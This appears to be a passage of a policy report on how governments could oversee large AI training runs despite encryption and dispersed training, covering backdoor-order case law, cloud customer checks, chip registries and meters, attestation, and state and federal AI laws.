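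The argument assumes that the workarounds are easy to use, but that depends on the size of the training run. Dividing a leading run among providers takes many large contracts. Self-managed encryption is also less effective at avoiding oversight than Lu suggests, because only confidential computing can hide training on that scale, and a backdoor in the chips would defeat that protection. For a small run, a developer that needs only a few dozen chips can buy them and avoid the cloud altogether. Lu notes that some potentially harmful models need little compute.

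Evasion by some people does not make a law invalid either. In *TikTok v. Garland* (January 2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned in the United States. Users and companies challenging the law objected that it ignored other apps that collected similar data. The court replied that the government need not deal with every part of a problem at once, and it gave considerable weight to the government's judgment on national security.

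The court assumed in that case that intermediate scrutiny applied. Under this test, a law must serve an important government interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary, but it need not be the least restrictive option. The Sixth Circuit chose the same test for encryption code in *Junger*, as did the Second Circuit in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), when it upheld a ban on distributing software that unlocked DVDs. If courts applied this test to a backdoor order, the government would be much more likely to win than under strict scrutiny. If they decided that the tool was purely functional, the free-speech objection to writing it would fail.

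The choice of test also explains why evidence that developers can evade a rule might defeat a backdoor mandate but not a reporting rule. Lu acknowledges that developers could structure their training runs to avoid reporting, yet she expects courts to uphold a reporting rule because the test for factual disclosures is lenient.

Even under strict scrutiny, the burden on innocent customers is a stronger objection than the existence of workarounds, because that burden would remain even if nobody could evade the law. The government also has narrower options, such as collecting records of chip-hours, seeking a warrant for a particular customer or demanding the data from the developer. Companies cannot claim the Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination, so an American developer would have few grounds for refusing a valid order to decrypt its own files, though a foreign developer might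 ignore such an order.

Bernabei and colleagues are more optimistic than Lu about monitoring, partly because leading AI companies had already agreed to share safety information with the government. They recommend that monitoring software in the chips collect only limited information, such as whether a training run has passed a compute threshold, and no training data. However, they would also let it record copies of a model's weights. The weights are among a developer's most valuable secrets and would count as content under Lu's distinction, so collecting them would bring back much of the Fourth Amendment objection.

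### Britain's order to Apple

Britain has a law that allows the kind of order Lu thinks the US Constitution forbids. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister can, with the approval of an independent judicial commissioner, require a company to maintain the ability to remove encryption. British courts can review such an order, but they cannot strike down the Act.

In early 2025, news organisations reported that the British government had secretly used this power to demand access to encrypted backups in Apple's cloud storage. In February, Apple stopped offering its strongest backup encryption to new users in Britain and said existing users there would eventually have to turn it off. It did not announce a backdoor. American officials objected to the order because it could have exposed Americans' data, and in August they said Britain had agreed to drop it. That autumn, the press reported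 a new order limited to British users.

British customers therefore lost a security feature, including those under no suspicion, while anyone determined to hide files could still encrypt them before uploading. The Act's duty to remove encryption covers only protection applied by the company or on its behalf, so a cloud company would not have to unlock files that a customer had encrypted independently.

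## Oversight measures that remain when the provider sees little

A government can learn a lot about large training runs without ordering anyone to break encryption. It can track chips, accept signed evidence from the hardware, require cloud companies to identify their biggest customers, or require developers to report their own work. These measures differ greatly in maturity. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that bind developers directly, but nobody has built a working prototype of a chip that meters its own use for a regulator.

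### Checking the largest customers

Under the KYC scheme that Egan and Heim proposed, a provider would first collect a large customer's proof of incorporation, the names of its directors and the identities of its beneficial owners, meaning anyone who controls the company or owns at least a quarter of it. The provider would check these details against government registries, ask in general terms what the compute was for, and find out whether the customer planned to sublet it. It would then report customers that matched a high-risk profile set by the government. Possible warning signs include unclear funding, heavy data traffic to or from a country of concern, and a request for far more compute than leading models need.

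The provider would track each customer's total chip-hours and begin the checks before the total reached the threshold. Egan and Heim suggested an initial threshold of about the compute used for GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train, so that only a handful of customers would reach it. The checks would then cost far less than the banking rules. American financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022.

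Encryption hardly affects identity checks, because they don't use the data customers process in the cloud. But providers would have to store the home addresses and identity numbers of the people who run AI companies, and protect those records from hackers. Ownership is also hard to verify. The US Treasury began collecting ownership details from most companies in 2024 but exempted American ones in March 2025, so providers would depend more on what customers told them.

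Ansari rates the checks as "near-term", meaning they need engineering work but no new science. A single provider could begin at once, but coordination is harder because a customer that one provider turns away can go to another, perhaps in another country. Cloud computing has no equivalent of the Financial Action Task Force, the international body that addresses this problem in banking by setting common standards and publishing a list of countries with weak safeguards.

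### Linking records held by rival companies

The simplest way to find a run divided among providers is to have each provider report customers whose usage is well below the threshold, so that the government can add up the totals. If a rule applied at 10^26 operations, providers might report at 10^25, or about 8 million H100-hours at the utilisation assumed earlier. A developer with a run of 10^27 operations would then need more than 100 providers to avoid every report, instead of more than ten. But the government would also receive records about many more customers, most of whom had no run that the rule covered.

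Providers could reveal less by comparing their customer lists in scrambled form, a technique called private set intersection. Suppose providers A and B both have a customer whose tax number is 5. A chooses the secret number 3 and B chooses 7, and both keep only the remainder after dividing by 23.

- A calculates 5^3, which leaves 10, and sends the 10 to B. B calculates 10^7, which leaves 14.
- B calculates 5^7, which leaves 17, and sends the 17 to A. A calculates 17^3, which also leaves 14.

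The results match because both calculations raise 5 to the power of 21. A different tax number would produce a different result. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, so neither company can work back to the other's unshared customers. In 2019, Google published free software that matches two lists in a similar way and adds up figures attached to the matches.

For each matched customer, the providers could add up the customer's compute by masking their own figures with numbers that cancel in the total, as phones do in federated learning. If there were only two providers, they would need a stricter version that revealed only whether the total had passed the threshold, because each could otherwise subtract its own figure from the total and learn the other's.

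The mathematics is mature, but no cloud company is known to use it for oversight. It also fails if companies with different owners on paper each rent part of a run. Providers would then have to compare the timing and volume of their customers' traffic, which is more intrusive. Emmanouil Seferis and Tim Fist concluded in 2025 that detecting structuring was probably feasible.

Competition law is a separate obstacle, because cloud companies that knew one another's largest customers could use the information to fix prices or divide up the market. Private matching lowers this risk but may not remove it, and Egan and Heim recommended that the government publish guidance on what the antitrust laws allow. The PATRIOT Act already protects banks from liability when they share information about suspected money laundering under its rules. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption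 to defense bill*, reports that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in that year's defence legislation, though negotiations over it continued. Such an exemption would not necessarily cover cloud companies' customer records.

Providers also face limits on what they may tell the government. Members of Congress Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act in June 2026. According to IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026), it would let providers report suspected misuse by customers linked to US adversaries. The sponsors said existing law stops companies from disclosing customers' content or records to the government. Moolenaar also said the bill would require companies to verify users' identities, but reporting would be voluntary, so a provider could stay silent to keep a lucrative customer.

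### Registering chips and checking where they are

Tracking the hardware does not require a cloud company's cooperation. The table gives Ansari's ratings for the main proposals. "Requires R&D" means an idea is plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" means it has no clear path to one.

| Measure | What a government would learn | Use against the workarounds | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
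| Physical inspection | Which machines are at a site | Finds the sites of a dispersed run, if inspectors know where to look | Currently deployable |
| Chip registry | Who owns each chip | Adds up one owner's chips across sites | Near-term |
| Location check | Roughly where a chip is | Detects chips that have moved to another country | Near-term |
| On-chip usage meter | How many operations a chip has performed | Works on encrypted and dispersed jobs | Requires R&D |
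| Networking limit in the chip | Nothing; it restricts cluster size | Weak against low-communication training | Speculative |

A registry would record each advanced chip's identity and owner from the factory to the scrapyard, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories could make such chips, so registration could begin there. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, add that high-end AI chips made up less than one in 400,000 of all chips produced, so the rules would barely affect other electronics.

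A chip registry would help most with companies that train in their own data centres, since no cloud company has records of their work. It would help less with rented chips, because the registered owner would be the cloud company, not the developer. The registry would also have to include the millions of chips already sold, and it would be sensitive because it would show how much compute every company and government had.

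Location checks rely on the speed of light. A trusted server sends a chip a random number, the chip signs it with its built-in key and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. If a reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. A server in Singapore could use such a reply to confirm that a chip had not gone to mainland China, which is farther off. Delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer. The method depends on the key staying inside the chip.

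Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers could provide such checks worldwide for less than $1 million over several years. The H100 already has suitable security hardware. But knowing where a chip is does not show who is using it, and a customer anywhere can rent a chip in Singapore.

### The chip bills before Congress

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require checks on exported AI chips to detect smuggling. A House committee passed a version in March 2026 that would let the Commerce Department choose the method. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as site inspections, company statements, and signals from the chip. Only the signals would require the timing system described above.

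The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. NVIDIA has not publicly confirmed this. Foster's account fits the engineering estimates better than the association's statement does, at least for software checks on chips that already have a signing key.

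The committee's version gave the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. It also described on-site audits as "periodic". In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, the blogger Rehman (2026) objects that owners who can predict a visit can prepare for it. Nuclear inspectors use short-notice visits for this reason.

House Republicans released the text of the annual defence bill on 8 December 2026. The bill includes the Chip Security Act and two other bills on exports, according to *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported the same day that the House could vote within the week, and that the bill would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access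 to AI chips.

That goes further than the export rule of November 2026, which controls the supply of chips to overseas data centres. A provider must know who its customer is to determine whether it needs a licence, so the requirement would indirectly introduce identity checks for some foreign customers. The effect would depend on how freely the department granted licences. Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on Chinese access to American clouds, because customers would move to other suppliers and the United States would lose both the business and its ability to see what they were doing. The government could not learn what a customer had trained from tracking or licensing alone.

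### Registering clusters by speed or by memory

The 2023 US executive order required reporting of computing clusters that could reach 10^20 operations per second, but only if their internal connections were faster than 100 gigabits per second. Low-communication training makes it easier to stay under such a threshold, because one run can use several smaller clusters with slow links between them.

A limit based on memory would be harder to avoid, because every DiLoCo site has to train a full copy of the model. In the 400-billion-weight example, each site needs 80 H100s, which have 6.4 terabytes of memory in total. Their combined peak speed is about 8 × 10^16 operations per second, less than a thousandth of the order's limit, so a government that registered only clusters above that limit would miss every site. If it registered all clusters with at least 6.4 terabytes of chip memory, it would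 find each site, however slowly the sites communicated.

A memory limit for registration would also cover many other clusters. The MIT cluster used in the early classification experiments had 448 chips with 32 gigabytes each, or about 14 terabytes, so a university with hardware from 2017 would have to register. If Epoch AI's estimate of the world's AI compute is right, there were enough chips at the end of 2025 for well over 100,000 clusters of this size. A government could handle that many only if registration were very simple, perhaps just an owner, an address and a chip count. A memory limit would also miss projects like Pluralis-8B, in which each contributor's machine held only a few layers of the model.

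### Meters and limits inside the chip

A meter inside the chip could count operations regardless of what the customer encrypted or where the chip was. Of the three designs Ansari compares, the cheapest would reuse the performance counters already in chips. He considers it the weakest against a determined adversary because engineers built the counters for debugging and firmware can access them. NVIDIA also disables the counters in full protected mode, so a meter would have to report a total without exposing the customer's program.

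Another design scatters small security blocks across the chip. Each has an allowance that shrinks as the chip works and needs an authorised top-up before it runs out. Using 10,000 blocks of 40,000 transistors each would take up 400 million of an H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5%. The remaining design puts a separate "guarantee processor" in a sealed enclosure, where it monitors everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. This design is easier to protect from tampering, but nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down.

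Leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such meters, according to an estimate Ansari cites, and it would take four more years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If work began in January 2027, meters would be widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035. Developers could keep using their existing chips in the meantime.

A meter in each chip would still not show which chips had worked on the same model. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting the links between chips so that the hardware can prove which ones were connected. The same mechanism could limit how many chips work together. It would help check a developer's claims about one cluster, but it would not record the updates that a dispersed run also exchanges over ordinary networks. O'Gara and colleagues list tampering by state-backed attackers, the protection of trade secrets and the variety of cluster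 designs as unsolved problems.

Another proposed measure is a chip that works only with a valid licence. Ansari describes one proposal in which a chip would slow to 1% of its normal speed when its licence expired. The political difficulty is at least as large as the technical one, since few governments would want to depend on chips that another government could switch off.

Limits on networking look least promising. One proposal would restrict communication outside an approved group of chips to less than 1 gigabyte (8 gigabits) per second. If the limit applied to each chip, a group of 80 could still send 640 gigabits per second in total, about twice what Charles and colleagues calculated for ordinary training of a 405-billion-weight model across data centres. If it applied to the whole group, it would stop ordinary training, but 8 gigabits per second is close to the 13 that DiLoCo needs even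 before compression. A limit strict enough to prevent low-communication training would interfere with much other scientific computing, and Ansari found no study of where to set the limit.

### Proof from the customer's own hardware

Attestation, which assures a customer that a protected machine is genuine, could also help a regulator check what the customer claims about a job.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 7 billion weights on biological data. The developer wants to prove that the run stayed below 10^23 operations, the 2023 order's threshold for such models, and that the finished model did badly on a test of dangerous knowledge. It does not want to reveal the weights, code or data.

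1. The developer and the regulator agree on a measuring program. Each calculates its fingerprint, a short number that changes if anyone alters the program.
2. The developer loads the program, its own code and its encrypted data into a protected machine with eight B200s. The hardware signs a report containing the program's fingerprint, and the regulator checks the signature.
3. The program records a fingerprint of the starting weights and feeds the training data to the model, counting tokens as it goes. After 100 billion tokens, it calculates 6 × (7 × 10^9) × 10^11 = 4.2 × 10^21 operations. This takes about nine days.
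4. The program takes a fingerprint of the finished weights and gives the model the regulator's test. The questions arrive encrypted, so the developer cannot train the model on the answers.
5. The program signs a short statement with both fingerprints, the number of operations and the test score. The regulator receives only that statement.

Both fingerprints are necessary. The first helps the regulator check that the developer didn't start with a mostly trained model. For this, the developer has to show that the starting weights were random, for example by generating them from a number the regulator chose. The second lets the regulator confirm later that the model on sale is the one that was tested.

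In this example, the bill alone would be enough to check compute, because eight B200s cannot perform 10^23 operations in nine days, even at full speed in their fastest number format. Signed statements are more useful for facts a bill can't show, such as the test score or the type of data. They could also help with training spread across sites. If each site's statement included fingerprints of the shared weights it received at every exchange, a regulator could match statements from different cloud companies and add up the operations.

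Parts of this already work. Protected machines with eight chips are on sale, and Guo and colleagues' system produces signed records of federated training. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that runs safety benchmarks on a Llama model inside protected hardware. Nobody is known to have demonstrated the whole procedure on a leading training run with thousands of chips.

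Ansari rates attestation of this kind as requiring R&D. One of his reasons, that protected mode covers only one AI chip, is out of date for the B200. His other reasons still apply. Researchers have repeatedly broken an earlier Intel system for protected computing, and if a cryptographic method built into a chip becomes unsafe, the owner has to replace the chip. A developer that a regulator is checking may also own the machine, and so have the motive and the physical access to attack it.

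In an alternative that relies less on secure hardware, the developer saves the weights at intervals during training and records the data used in between. An inspector picks some intervals at random, repeats the training for them and compares the results with the saved weights. If the records for 1% of the intervals are false, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, because 0.99^300 is about 0.05. The inspector has to see the data and weights for the sampled intervals, so one proposal would run the checks on a neutral cluster that both sides trust. These protocols are still at the research stage.

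All such proofs need the customer's cooperation, because the customer chooses what to load into the protected machine and can hide a training run by not asking the hardware to sign anything. A rule can address this by requiring large customers to account for their chip-hours. Suppose a customer has rented 90 million H100-hours from a provider, and signed statements show that 80 million went on serving users and training small models. The other 10 million hours are too few for a run of 10^26 operations, which takes at least 14 million on those chips. The provider could end its inquiry without seeing any code, unless the customer also had chips elsewhere.

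### Duties on developers

A developer knows how much compute it has used, even if it has encrypted the work and split it among ten cloud companies. Laws that require the developer itself to report its compute use therefore still work in these cases, as long as the government knows who the developer is and can punish it for lying.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by dividing the training into stages. Large developers must publish a safety framework, and serious incidents must be reported to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) gives the law's deadline for reporting incidents as 72 hours and its maximum fine for a first violation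 as $1 million.

Both states apply their main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This spares small companies but also exempts a start-up that has raised a lot of money and sold little. A fine of $1 million is also small compared with the cost of the compute, which was $166 million for a run of 10^26 operations at the price assumed earlier.

These laws rely largely on what developers report about themselves. Illinois has gone further with SB 315, signed in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

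Voluntary federal audits may come sooner. Under the White House accord of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before the standards are set. Amazon and Microsoft, two of the largest cloud companies, are not among the six.

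An auditor inside a company could compare the chips it owns and rents with its internal logs of what ran on them. This would address the oldest gap in cloud oversight, which is that it misses developers with their own data centres, provided audit standards cover compute as well as safety procedures. The audit would expose trade secrets to outsiders, and an auditor chosen and paid by the company has a reason not to offend it. Audits also would not cover a developer that nobody has identified, a foreign state, or a volunteer network with no company behind it.

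Employees can report information that is missing from a provider's records. A leading training run involves many engineers, and dividing it among providers would add contracts and people who know about them. SB 53 protects staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel. But the protection is for employees whose job is to assess or manage safety risks, so it may not cover an engineer who connects the sites or a cloud company salesperson who notices something odd.

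Banking law offers informants money as well as protection. Egan and Heim note that in 2022 Congress increased the rewards for reporting money laundering, and informants can now receive 10% to 30% of large penalties. At the same rates, an informant would receive at most $300,000 from a $1 million fine, which is less than many leading AI engineers earn in a year.
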